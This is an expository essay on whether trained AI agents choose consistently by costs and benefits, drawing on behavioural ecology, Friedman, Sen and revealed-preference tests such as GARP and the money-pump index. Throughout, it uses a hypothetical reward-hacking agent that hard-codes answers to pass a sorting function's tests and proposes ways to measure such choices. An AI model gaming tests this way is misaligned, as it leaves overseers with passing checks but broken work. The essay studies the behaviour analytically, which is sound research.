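# Whether AI agents are rational in the sense of consistent cost-benefit choice

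## What it means to choose rationally without reasoning

Economists and biologists often call an agent rational when its choices fit together as if somebody were weighing costs against benefits, without claiming that the agent thinks. Such an agent takes an action less often when its cost rises and more often when its benefit rises. A shopper who buys less coffee after a price rise fits this description, and so does a bird that leaves a bush when the berries run low, whatever goes on inside either of them. In everyday speech and most of philosophy, by contrast, a rational person is one who has good reasons and draws sound conclusions from them.

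The difference matters for artificial agents. Companies now train systems that write software, search the web and work through long tasks with little supervision, and these systems sometimes find shortcuts that satisfy whoever checks their work. Observers readily describe this behavior in terms of costs and benefits. Whether that description fits depends on the pattern of the systems' choices, which researchers can study without first settling whether the systems think.

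### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent, in this sense, is anything that responds to its situation with an action that affects the situation it meets next. A thermostat just about qualifies. A trained agent is one that developed its responses through an automatic process of trial and adjustment. Because no programmer wrote down what it should do in each case, its behaviour can surprise the people who built it.

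Training produces a policy, which is a rule stored in the system that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In large current systems the rule takes the form of billions of numbers, and nobody can read it as a list of instructions. Because the policy gives probabilities, an agent can act differently in the same situation without any change in its policy. For example, an agent whose policy gives the left-hand door a probability of 0.7 will go through it about seven times in ten. Evidence about an agent's choices therefore has to come from frequencies over many trials.

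Reward is the number that training assigns to behaviour and uses to make that behaviour more or less likely. When a system wins a game, for example, the training program records a 1 and slightly adjusts the system's stored numbers so that the moves it played become more probable in similar positions. After a loss, the program adjusts them the other way. Reward changes the policy during training, but the finished agent need not represent reward, pursue it or have any access to it. Once training stops, there may be no reward at all, though the behaviour it shaped remains.

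A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. The model writes text, a surrounding program carries out the parts it treats as commands, and the results go back to the model as more text, after which it writes the next command. A long task may take hundreds of rounds. These agents also write out what looks like deliberation, which makes it easy to confuse reasoning well with choosing consistently. An agent may list pros and cons and then do what it would have done anyway, and it may also trade off costs and benefits very consistently without writing any reasoning.

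Designers can seldom reward exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure. A shortcut, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns the reward or passes the check without doing what the designers wanted. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a faulty sorting function and ten tests, and the reward depends on how many tests pass. The agent could repair the function, or it could write one that recognises the ten test lists and returns the expected answers. Both versions pass every test, but only the repaired one can sort an eleventh list. *The roots of rationality*, a survey of adaptive behaviour across the sciences by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, includes the general problem among ten principles of rationality as proxy failure, in which a process that optimises for an imperfect stand-in for an objective can drift away from the objective.

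The hard-coded function looks like a good cost-benefit choice because it earns full reward for a fraction of the work. Whether the agent produces it for that reason depends on which sense of "rational" is meant.

### Three meanings of rationality

Alex Kacelnik, an Oxford behavioural ecologist who has studied choice in starlings, proposed separate labels for what psychologists, economists and biologists mean by rationality, to prevent misunderstandings between them. PP-rationality, named for psychology and philosophy, concerns the reasoning behind a decision, including whether the agent had grounds for its beliefs and whether its conclusion followed from them. E-rationality, named for economics, concerns whether choices meet certain formal conditions of consistency. The simplest is that an agent that picks A over B and B over C does not then pick C over A. Bhui and colleagues note that choices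 meeting these conditions can be represented as maximising a stable ranking, regardless of the process that produced them, and that researchers have recently applied this conception to artificial intelligence. B-rationality, named for biology, concerns whether behaviour serves what a selection process favours, which for animals is fitness, roughly the number of descendants, and for which the nearest equivalent in a trained agent is reward.

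These meanings call for different evidence. To judge PP-rationality, an observer has to examine how the agent reached its choice, by asking the agent or looking inside it. A record of choices is enough to judge E-rationality, provided the options varied enough to reveal an inconsistency. Judging B-rationality also requires knowing what the selection process favours and what else the agent could have done.

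An agent can therefore be rational in one of these ways and in neither of the others. A bird that always flew to the landing place farthest from food would choose consistently but starve. Another bird might pick seeds over worms at dawn and worms over seeds at noon because its needs had changed. An observer who wrote down only "seeds" and "worms" would record a reversal of preference, even though this behaviour kept the bird alive. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a comment on a chapter by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, credit that chapter with the general result that the rationality axioms of economics are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour.

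Good reasoning is distinct from both B-rationality and E-rationality. A doctor may justify every prescription soundly from what she knew at the time, yet over a year treat similar patients in ways that no single ranking of treatments could explain. A plant that grows towards a window benefits from doing so without reasoning. In the sorting function example, the agent that hard-codes the answers is B-rational with respect to its reward because it earns the maximum, but this doesn't establish whether it is E-rational. Finding out whether it would stop hard-coding under a heavy penalty requires imposing one and observing what the agent does.

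Bhui and colleagues also separate the irrational from the arational. An irrational agent fails a standard it could have met, whereas the standard does not apply to an arational agent, because a stimulus mechanically triggers its behaviour. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies, for example, has probably not misjudged the danger of circling. A trained agent's shortcut could likewise be a fixed response produced by training, rather than a good or bad trade-off.

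It can make sense to call a choice rational when no reasoning lies behind it, because even a very deliberate agent makes some choices without deliberating. An agent that reasons about what to do must also settle how long to reason. If it reasons about that too, it must settle how long to spend on that reasoning, and so on without end. Bhui and colleagues conclude that any decision system needs some inflexible core to stop this regress, and they suggest that slower processes such as learning and evolution may have shaped the core. The choices an agent makes without deliberating can still be better or worse, and an observer can judge them only by their pattern and results.

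### Friedman's "as if"

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of judging choices by their pattern alone, in a 1953 essay on the methods of economics. In the textbook theory of the firm, businessmen equate marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) with marginal revenue (the income from selling it). Critics had complained that real businessmen do not consult schedules of either. Friedman replied that the theory requires only that firms behave as if they had made the calculation, whatever businessmen actually think, and that it should be judged by its predictions.

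Milton Friedman compared the firm to a tree. Leaves are positioned roughly as if each sought the most sunlight its neighbours left available. This gives testable predictions: in his examples, the foliage should be denser on the south side, and less so where something shades that side. The leaves don't actually seek light. They grow more thickly where it falls, and this passive process produces the same arrangement as a deliberate search would. An expert billiard player likewise shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion, though if asked how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out.

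Friedman argued that selection would produce such a pattern in firms. A firm whose habits happen to bring it close to maximum returns prospers and expands, while a firm with worse habits loses resources and can survive only on outside money. The habits may have come from imitation or luck. In Kacelnik's terms, this is an argument from B-rationality to E-rationality. Its weakness is that selection works only on situations that have already occurred. A firm with excellent habits for ordinary years can go badly wrong in the first year that is unlike any before it, and until then its record will look exactly like that of a firm that calculates.

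Friedman partly conceded this, because he wanted a hypothesis to include the range over which it holds. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather, or for the same ball dropped from 30,000 feet. He argued that the presence of air is no objection to the formula where it works, but that the hypothesis is not usable without a statement of where it works. Similarly, the claim that an agent "chooses as if it maximised X" is incomplete until someone adds which choices it covers and within what range of costs.

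Friedman also held that success in predicting one class of facts gives only indirect support for claims about another. In another of the essay's examples, the assumption that firms maximise their returns, partly by acquiring monopoly power, might correctly predict which industries adopt a certain system of delivered prices. It would not follow that a court could rely on the same assumption to convict those firms of conspiracy. Similarly, observers who find that a cost-benefit model predicts when an agent takes shortcuts have learned much less about what the agent intends, if it intends anything.

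Economists have never agreed on how to interpret Friedman's essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a Cambridge collection of studies of the essay, calls it the most cited, influential and controversial piece of methodological writing in twentieth-century economics. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, argues that readers have seriously misread it, since some of its statements, taken together, fit none of the usual interpretations. Research on trained agents needs only the modest part of Friedman's position, that as-if maximisation is a claim about behaviour and that behaviour can refute it. His stronger claim, that the inner process is irrelevant, is harder to accept, because knowing the process is often the best way to predict where the pattern will fail. For example, someone who knows that leaves grow towards light but do not travel can predict that a tree turned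 around overnight will not have its leaves in the best positions for sunlight the next morning.

### Sen's complaint

Amartya Sen thought that economists set too low a standard for calling a person rational. In his 1977 essay *Rational fools*, he described a view he called definitional egoism, on which a person always maximises his own utility unless he is inconsistent. The person is an egoist by definition, because the economist records whatever he consistently chooses as what he prefers, and whatever he prefers as his interest. A mother who gives her dinner to her child and a miser who hoards his therefore both count as maximising their own utility.

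*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), a short post on a philosophy blog, reproduces the best-known passage of Sen's essay. The theory gives each person one ranking of the alternatives, which is supposed to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his view of what ought to be done and describe what he actually does. Sen wrote that a person might be rational in the limited sense of never contradicting himself in his choices, but that if he has no use for the distinctions between these things, "he must be a bit of a fool".

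A trained agent's ranking doesn't need to represent its welfare to predict its behaviour, so a thin notion may be good enough for that purpose. This objection applies only when people move from the thin notion to a thick one, and conclude from consistent choices that the agent has interests or a view of what it ought to do.

Sen's later criticism applies even to the thin notion. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called the idea of internal consistency confused, arguing that we can't determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. His best-known illustration is a dinner guest who would like the last apple in the basket but takes nothing because taking the last one is rude. If there were two apples, he would take one. He therefore chooses nothing over an apple when there is one apple, and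 an apple over nothing when there are two. This violates a standard consistency condition, though anyone who knows about table manners would see nothing inconsistent in his choices.

Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, accepts that finding out whether someone behaves inconsistently requires looking past their choices to their motives. But intentional explanations always refer to the context of a choice, and he denies that this puts Sen's cases at odds with the standard theory. A common repair is to include the context in the options, so that "the last apple", which the guest turned down, is a different option from "one of two apples". This works, but an observer who may redescribe the options after seeing the choices can make any behaviour count as consistent. Bhui and colleagues acknowledge the same lingering worry about explanations from optimality in general,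 that without clear constraints a theorist could explain everything as optimal in some form.

An agent can choose consistently without weighing costs against benefits. Suppose an agent faces two buttons and always presses the left one, regardless of the costs and benefits of each. Its choices never conflict, and a utility function that ranks pressing left above everything else accounts for all of them. To distinguish this agent from one that weighs costs, an experimenter has to vary the costs and also needs a standard, independent of the agent's choices, for how much each variation should matter. Such a standard is a currency, a quantity in which an agent's benefits and costs can be compared.

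### Starlings that walk or fly

Biologists who study foraging have long used a standard of this sort. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) contrast this practice with that of economics and psychology, where the observer often starts from the behaviour and infers whatever utility would explain it. The biologist instead postulates a currency, based on what would help the animal survive and reproduce, and then checks the animal's choices against it. Bateson and Kacelnik noted that most existing models used average net energy intake per unit of time over the long run, which combines gains, losses and time in a single figure.

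Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, tested rival currencies against the same data. Their starlings could earn food by walking or by flying. Flying brought food faster than walking but used much more energy. The experimenters fixed the amount of flight required for one food reward, then adjusted the number of walks required for the same reward until the bird showed no preference. This procedure, called titration, gave an indifference point for each of 11 different amounts of flight.

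An indifference point carries far more information than a plain choice. Almost any theory can accommodate a bird's preference for flying over walking. But if an experimenter measures how much walking the bird will accept in place of a given amount of flying, the result is a number that can show a theory's prediction to be wrong.

The three currencies in the contest were the gross rate of gain (energy gained per second, ignoring what the bird burns), the net rate of gain (energy gained minus energy burned, per second) and efficiency (energy gained per unit of energy burned, ignoring time). Each implies its own indifference point, and a little algebra gives all of them. Let S be the energy in one reward, f the seconds of flying that earn it and w the seconds of walking that earn it. Let m_f and m_w be the energy that the bird burns in each second of flying and of walking. A bird that flies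 for one reward gains S, burns m_f × f and takes f seconds, so that

net rate from flying = (S − m_f × f) / f = S/f − m_f

and, by the same steps,

net rate from walking = S/w − m_w.

The bird should be indifferent when these are equal. Setting S/w − m_w = S/f − m_f, moving m_w across, dividing by S and inverting gives

w = 1 / (1/f + (m_w − m_f)/S).

Flying burns more energy than walking, so m_w − m_f is negative, the denominator is smaller than 1/f, and w is larger than f. The bird should therefore accept more seconds of walking than of flying for the same food. How many more depends on the difference in energy use relative to the size of the reward.

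The other two currencies are simpler. A bird that chose by gross rate would compare S/f with S/w, so it would be indifferent when w = f. A bird that chose by efficiency would compare S/(m_f × f) with S/(m_w × w), so it would be indifferent when w = f × m_f/m_w.

Some invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from the birds, show how far apart these predictions lie. Let a reward contain 1,000 joules and take 10 seconds of flying, and let flying burn 30 joules a second and walking 2. The net-rate formula gives w = 1/(0.1 − 0.028) = 1/0.072, or about 13.9 seconds. As a check, flying then nets 100 − 30 = 70 joules a second and walking nets 72 − 2 = 70. Gross rate puts the indifference point at 10 seconds, and efficiency puts it at 150. The gaps change as the flight requirement changes, with the other numbers held where they were:

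| Flying time per reward | Walking time at indifference: gross rate | Net rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 s | 5.8 s | 75 s |
| 10 s | 10 s | 13.9 s | 150 s |
| 20 s | 20 s | 45.5 s | 300 s |
| 30 s | 30 s | 187.5 s | 450 s |

Gross rate gives a shallow straight line and efficiency a steep one. Net rate gives a curve that stays close to the gross-rate line while flights are short, then bends sharply upwards as the energy gained from flying falls towards the energy spent. At 30 seconds of flight, in these numbers, the bird gains only 3.3 joules a second after expenses. A noisy measurement at a single flight requirement might have fitted two theories at once, but measurements at eleven requirements trace out a shape that is hard to match by luck.

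The formulas also respond differently to the size of the reward. Doubling S to 2,000 joules lowers the net-rate prediction at 10 seconds of flight from 13.9 seconds to 11.6, because the extra energy used in flying is now smaller relative to the reward. The other two predictions don't change, because S cancels out of both.

*To walk or to fly?* reports strong support for net rate over its two rivals, both qualitatively and quantitatively. Bautista and colleagues (1998), in *Optimal Foraging and Beyond*, had earlier kept starlings in a closed economy, where the birds got all their food by flying or walking for it, and found that net rate fitted their choices and efficiency did not. Norberg (2021), in *Test of theory of foraging mode*, tested the idea on wild goldcrests, which he watched over eight years in a Swedish spruce forest. In winter these birds are short of time as well as food, and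 between 70 and 86 per cent of the resident population dies from early November to early March. When food was abundant, they hovered to reach prey, which uses a lot of energy. When it was scarce, they switched to slower methods that use less.

The invented numbers show why a bird maximising net rate would make that switch. The bird is indifferent between 10 seconds of flying and 13.9 seconds of walking. If food becomes half as common, both times double, and the bird should walk, because flying nets 20 joules a second and walking nets 34. If food becomes twice as common instead, the bird should fly, because flying nets 170 joules a second and walking nets 142. A bird maximising gross rate would fly in both cases, and one maximising efficiency would walk in both. The goldcrests are weaker evidence than the starlings because other conditions in a forest change along with the food supply.

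Net rate failed in one respect, because it did not predict that the starlings would forage for only a fraction of the time available to them. A resting bird gains no food and still burns energy, so all three currencies rank foraging above resting whenever foraging pays at all, and a bird that always maximised one of them would hardly have stopped. Bautista and colleagues suggest that the danger from predators may differ between resting and foraging but hardly at all between walking and flying, so that it affects the decision to forage but not the choice between the two modes. Alternatively, they suggest, the explanation may lie in the birds' mechanisms of choice and the experimental set-up, in which a fixed amount of effort always brought a reward, as it seldom does in nature. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the result was known. The experiment established that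 one currency governs the choice between walking and flying, but not that it governs starling behaviour in general.

Net rate fit the data best of the three currencies the experimenters tested, but others they didn't test might do as well. Adding a small penalty for fatigue to the net-rate formula, for example, would probably produce a fit nearly as close. Friedman made the general point in the same essay that if one hypothesis is consistent with the evidence, infinitely many are. The net-rate formula offers limited protection against this problem because it leaves little freedom. An experimenter can measure the energy in the food and the energy used in flying separately, as the 1998 study did for flight, and then has nothing left to adjust. An economist who infers a utility function from the choices themselves has far more room to adjust it.

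The experiment doesn't show how the birds make their choices. No one supposes that a starling divides joules by seconds. It might keep a running impression of how rewarding each mode has been, or follow a rule about hunger and tiredness that evolution tuned to give nearly the same results as the formula. The indifference points would be the same either way, so the starlings can count as E-rational over this range of choices even though we don't know whether they are PP-rational.

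### A working definition

The starling example suggests a standard for trained agents. An agent chooses rationally about costs if one currency, fixed in advance, predicts its choices as costs and benefits change.

The observer has to use a single currency, because switching currencies from one choice to the next could explain any behaviour. The observer also has to fix the currency in advance because, as Sen's dinner guest and the left-button agent show, some description can make any behaviour look rational after the fact. The predictions need not be exact. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, so a currency predicts well if the frequencies of those actions change when it implies they should, and by about as much. It may predict well only over some range of choices, as with the starlings' walking and resting, and the claim should state that range.

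The costs have to change because we can't tell a trade-off from a habit if they stay the same. We should then measure the agent's price response, which is the change in how often it takes an action when that action's cost or benefit changes and all else stays fixed. The currency, meaning the quantity the agent's choices maximise, is harder to pick for a trained agent than for a bird. Reward is the obvious candidate, as fitness is for an animal, but a trained agent's choices may follow some stand-in for reward. Starlings at a feeder, for example, choose as if they were maximising energy per second, which is a stand-in for fitness.

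An experimenter could test the agent with the faulty sorting function against this definition by first settling on a currency, such as reward minus a fixed amount for each step of work. The experimenter could then raise the number of tests from ten to a thousand, so that copying out the expected answers took much longer, and count how often the agent still did it. If the agent kept hard-coding answers at the same rate even when an honest repair would earn full marks in far fewer steps, it would fail the definition, however much reward hard-coding had earned it in the past. If it stopped hard-coding at about the point where the two options were equal in that currency, it would pass, whether or not it had reasoned about the choice.

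## How choices are tested for consistency

An experimenter has to choose a currency before testing the agent with the faulty sorting function. Economists have a weaker test that doesn't require one. It checks whether a finite list of choices that an agent made at different prices could all have come from one stable ranking of the options. If they couldn't, no single currency explains the choices exactly. Even if they could, the experimenter still has to find out which currency lies behind the ranking.

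### From purchases to a ranking

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 to spend on apples and pears. On the first occasion, an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, and the agent buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On the second occasion, an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. The budget could also be something other than money. For example, an experimenter could give a language-model agent ten minutes of computing time to divide between two kinds of task, and vary how long each kind takes.

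If an agent buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, economists call the first directly revealed preferred to the second. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less, because the agent could have had that bundle and something extra. To find such comparisons, we price each bundle on both occasions:

| Bundle | Cost with apples at 2, pears at 1 | Cost with apples at 1, pears at 2 |
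|---|---|---|
| 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 8 |
| 2 apples, 4 pears | 8 | 10 |
| 2 apples, 6 pears | 10 | 14 |
| 6 apples, 2 pears | 14 | 10 |

The agent spent 10 on 4 apples and 2 pears when 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost 8, so it ranks the first bundle strictly higher. On the second occasion, it bought 2 apples and 4 pears when the other bundle would have cost 2 less, which implies the opposite ranking. No single ranking can place each bundle strictly above the other, so the two choices are inconsistent.

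Another agent might buy 2 apples and 6 pears on the first occasion and 6 apples and 2 pears on the second. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 14, more than the agent could spend, so we can't tell from either purchase which bundle the agent prefers, and the two purchases can't conflict. This agent bought more of the cheaper fruit each time, unlike the inconsistent agent, which bought more of the expensive one.

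Three or more purchases can be inconsistent together even when no two of them conflict. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and spends all of it on one of three goods, A, B or C, each time. When they cost 2, 1 and 3 per unit, respectively, it buys five units of A, though five of B would have cost only 5. When they cost 3, 2 and 1, it buys five of B, though five of C would have cost 5. When they cost 1, 3 and 2, it buys five of C, though five of A would have cost 5. Five units of the remaining good would have cost 15 each time, which is over budget, so no two purchases conflict. Taken together, however, the purchases show the agent choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

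The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out all such loops. If a chain of comparisons of any length ranks bundle x at least as high as bundle y, the agent must never have bought y when x cost strictly less. The word "strictly" matters because an agent that is indifferent between two equally expensive bundles may buy either one.

### Afriat's theorem

The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a list of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using theorems of this kind to evaluate and train language models. He points out that once an agent's choices pass a test based on such a theorem, no further test of the same choices can rule out that the agent was maximising something.

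Maximising utility implies GARP, and this is easier to prove than the converse. Suppose the agent always buys the affordable bundle with the highest utility, and a little more of something is always better. Then the purchased bundle has at least as much utility as the other bundle in every direct comparison, and more in every strict one. Utility would never rise along a forbidden loop and would fall at least once, so it could not return to its starting value, as it must at the end of a loop. A maximiser therefore never produces such a loop.

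The other direction requires building a utility function from the purchases. Afriat's method gives each purchase t a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t, which represents the value of an extra unit of budget at that moment. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

For the agent that bought the cheap fruit, the bracket is 14 − 10 = 4 both ways. Setting both utility levels to 10 and both λs to 1 therefore works, since 0 is less than 4. The utility of any other bundle is then the lowest value that these numbers allow it, which for a apples and b pears comes to

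U(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b.

On the first occasion the agent can spend at most 10, so its utility, 2a + b, can't exceed 10. Two apples and six pears give exactly 10. The same reasoning shows that the second purchase also maximizes utility. For the inconsistent agent, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions, so each utility level would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

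The formula a^0.37 + b^0.37 (with the exponent rounded) also explains the same two purchases, but the two functions give different predictions at prices the agent has not yet faced. If apples cost 3 and pears cost 1, the first function predicts ten pears and no apples, while the second predicts about 1.1 apples and 6.6 pears.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, show that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function makes every purchase the cheapest way of reaching its own level of utility. This is cost-benefit choice in a limited sense, because the agent may aim for a different level of utility each time. In their example, a consumer buys one unit each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. He would have saved money by making the larger purchase on the day with lower prices, but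 his choices still satisfy GARP, since he might have wanted more on the expensive day because it was a holiday.

### Measuring how inconsistent an agent is

Hardly any real chooser satisfies GARP exactly over many varied choices, so economists also measure how far the choices miss it. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). A comparison counts only if the rejected bundle would have fitted within a fraction e of the budget, and the index is the highest e at which no forbidden loop remains. With e at 0.9, the inconsistent fruit buyer's budget is reduced to 9, and both rejected bundles cost 8, so the conflict remains. At 0.8, the reduced budget is 8, neither bundle is strictly cheaper, and the conflict disappears. This buyer's CCEI is therefore 0.8, and the consistent buyer's is 1.

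Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure inconsistency by how much money a trader could extract from an inconsistent agent. In the fruit example, a trader could buy each bundle when it costs 8 and sell it to the agent when the agent pays 10 for it. The trader would make 4 on sales of 20, so the money-pump index is 0.2. The trader is only a device for measurement, and the index doesn't show whether real exploitation would remove the inconsistency.

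Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated GARP at some point, but the typical index was only about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. They could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and the prices had been recorded with errors. However, they acknowledge that their statistical test rejects too seldom, which weakens this support for rationality.

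A long record can contain so many loops that averaging their indices is hard. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, counts over a trillion possible loops of length ten among 25 purchases. He therefore samples families of loops from which one can build all the others. On the same supermarket records, his estimates came close to the averages that Echenique and colleagues got from short loops alone.

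In the fruit example, 1 minus the CCEI equals the money-pump index, but only because the example is symmetrical. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, criticises the common reading of a CCEI of 0.8 as 20 per cent of income wasted. He gives an example of two purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 where buying each bundle at the other's prices would have saved 35 per cent. Polisson and Quah defend the index but interpret it more narrowly. They take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that, under any utility function, the agent could have saved about 20 per cent on at least one purchase and been just as well off, and that under some utility function it could not have saved much more than that on any purchase.

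Echenique's more serious complaint is that the index can be misleading about which of two agents is more consistent. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice acts on one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. Both score 0.8, because the index depends on the weakest link in each loop, not on how often the agent goes round it. In another example, the agent with the more unstable tastes gets the higher score, and he notes that the money-pump index has this problem too.

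The CCEI also has no natural pass mark. Hal Varian, who gave GARP its name, suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons". The CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if some comparisons in the loop are exact ties. Echenique, Lee and Shum construct an example of this with three purchases in which, for one choice of numbers, a trader could extract 0.99 out of total spending of 1.2. Andrews's remedy is to draw prices at random from a continuous range, so that exact ties almost never occur.

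### When the same agent chooses differently each time

An agent's policy gives only the probability of each choice, so one unlikely draw can create a loop in an otherwise consistent record of purchases. Consistency therefore needs a different definition from the one used so far, which treats each purchase as showing a fixed preference.

In a random utility model, the agent draws a utility for every option on each occasion and chooses the option with the highest. The most widely used version gives each option a fixed value and adds independent noise from a particular distribution. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to e raised to the power of its value, where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If option A is worth one unit more than B, the agent chooses A about 73 per cent of the time. Adding one unit to the cost of A lowers this to 50 per cent, and adding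 a second lowers it to 27 per cent. Such a cost-benefit chooser switches from A to B gradually as the cost of A rises, following a definite curve that an experimenter can check.

Stochastic transitivity is the probabilistic counterpart of the rule against loops. Its weak form requires that if the agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it picks A over C at least half the time. The fixed-value model always satisfies this condition, but a random utility model can violate it. Suppose an agent draws one of three rankings with equal probability: A above B above C, B above C above A, or C above A above B. It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, even though none of the three rankings contains a loop.

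A language model that sometimes answers like one sort of person and sometimes like another could produce this pattern, so Andrews recommends giving a model a single role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role. A mixture of rankings can't explain every pattern of choices, though. Any one ranking can be consistent with at most two of the comparisons "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture the frequencies of the three choices can't add up to more than 2. If an agent made each choice 80 per cent of the time, they would add up to 2.4.

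Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a stricter condition, which requires that adding a third option not change the odds between the first two. The fixed-value model implies this, because the odds between A and B depend only on their own values. Sensible agents can still violate it. Suppose the agent with the faulty sorting function is equally likely to repair the function or hard-code the answers, and the experimenter then adds a second, equally easy way to hard-code them. Independence requires that the agent choose each option a third of the time, which raises the rate of cheating from a half to two-thirds. But an agent that first decides whether to cheat, and only then how, would still repair the function half the time. The odds between repairing and the original method of hard-coding would change from 1:1 to 2:1, which would show that the agent treats the two methods as near-duplicates.

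An agent's choices are stronger evidence of inconsistency when a new option makes an old one more likely to be chosen than when it only changes the odds between old ones. Suppose an agent picks A over B 40 per cent of the time, but picks A 50 per cent of the time when C is also available. Any ranking that puts A first among the three also puts it above B, so no random utility model allows adding C to raise A's probability. An experimenter who sees only that the odds have changed should therefore check whether any old option became more likely before calling the agent inconsistent.

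### Whether the tests are too easy

An agent can pass these tests by luck. Suppose an agent splits its budget between apples and pears at random on each occasion, with every split equally likely and fractions of a fruit allowed. At the first prices it can buy up to 5 apples, and its bundle is affordable at the second prices only if it buys at least 3⅓, which happens one time in three. Its second bundle is affordable at the first prices only if it buys at least 3⅓ pears, which also happens one time in three. A conflict requires both, so this agent fails only one time in nine, and the consistent buyer's pass is therefore weak evidence that it is rational.

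A test's power is the probability that it catches an agent of a specified irrational kind. R Documentation's *bronars*, the manual page for a program that estimates power, describes the usual procedure, which is to simulate many consumers who spend their whole budget at random and calculate the share who violate the axiom. In the fruit example, offering each budget five times would raise the power from 11 per cent to about 75 per cent, and offering each ten times would raise it to about 97 per cent. But more budgets don't always help. If the second budget were 30 instead of 10, the agent could never have afforded its second bundle on the first occasion, so no conflict would be possible. Echenique and colleagues note that large swings in spending relative to prices weaken real tests in the same way.

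*How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* addresses this problem with a measure from the economist Reinhard Selten, which takes the share of observed outcomes that passed and subtracts the share of possible outcomes that would have passed. The consistent fruit buyer would score 1 − 8/9, or one-ninth. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the burden of proof by presuming that the consumer chooses at random and accepting approximate rationality only if the data refute this.

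A test with high power against random choice may still miss other kinds of irrationality. Echenique describes an agent with two conflicting sets of tastes that gets a CCEI of about 0.2 on one pair of budgets and passes outright on another, though random choosers would do equally well on both pairs. Habit is even harder to detect. An agent that spends its whole budget on apples at any price passes GARP no matter how many budgets it faces. It also buys fewer apples when their price rises, because the same budget buys fewer, and a random chooser does the same on average. A fall in purchases after a price rise therefore shows that an agent weighs costs only if the fall is larger than the budget alone would force.

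Describing the options too finely, as in the case of Sen's dinner guest, also makes the tests too easy. If an experimenter treated every rewording of a question to a language model as a new option, no reversal would ever count as a violation. Andrews instead counts violations that arise from paraphrase. That seems right if the experimenter has decided beforehand that wording shouldn't matter, but no record of choices could justify that decision. Allowing for unstable tastes can make the tests too easy as well because, as Echenique observes, sufficiently unstable preferences can explain any data.

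### Goals and errors

Knowing what an agent would do in every situation is not enough to determine its preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function, which represents the agent's goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and bias. We observe only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same one.

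Three of these combinations are very easy to construct. The agent might have no goals and a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward. It might perfectly pursue a reward that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Or it might have the negative of that reward and a planner that always picks the worst action. So an agent that keeps hard-coding answers despite a heavy penalty could be indifferent to the penalty, fond of hard-coding, or bad at avoiding penalties.

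Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper arguing that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the three trivial ones contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account of somebody's goals and biases must also record how strong each bias is and where it applies, which probably makes it longer, though they argue this informally and label it a conjecture. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a realistic account produces another explanation that fits equally well and is nearly the same length. They conclude that inferring an agent's goals requires some assumption about how it errs, which observation can't provide. The fixed-value model with random noise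 is one such assumption, but it goes wrong when an agent keeps making the same mistake.

I don't think anyone who wants to know what an agent is really after can get around this result. But the claim that an agent chooses rationally about costs, as defined earlier, is about its policy. To test it, the experimenter fixes the options, the currency and the price changes in advance, then predicts choices the agent has not yet made. A reward function that favors whatever the agent does can't be used to make these predictions, because nobody can write it down until the agent has acted. The reversed account makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so we could not tell from a success which of them is true. If the predictions failed, we would not know whether the agent has another currency or makes mistakes.

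Predicting an agent's choices is also a stricter test than checking them for consistency. Suppose that after the consistent buyer's two purchases, apples cost 3 and pears cost 1, with a budget of 10 as before. The buyer can't afford either of its earlier bundles at these prices, so its choices will satisfy GARP whatever it buys next. But an experimenter who has committed to the utility function a^0.37 + b^0.37 must predict about 1.1 apples and 6.6 pears, and if the agent buys ten pears, the prediction is wrong.

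## What the tests find in language models

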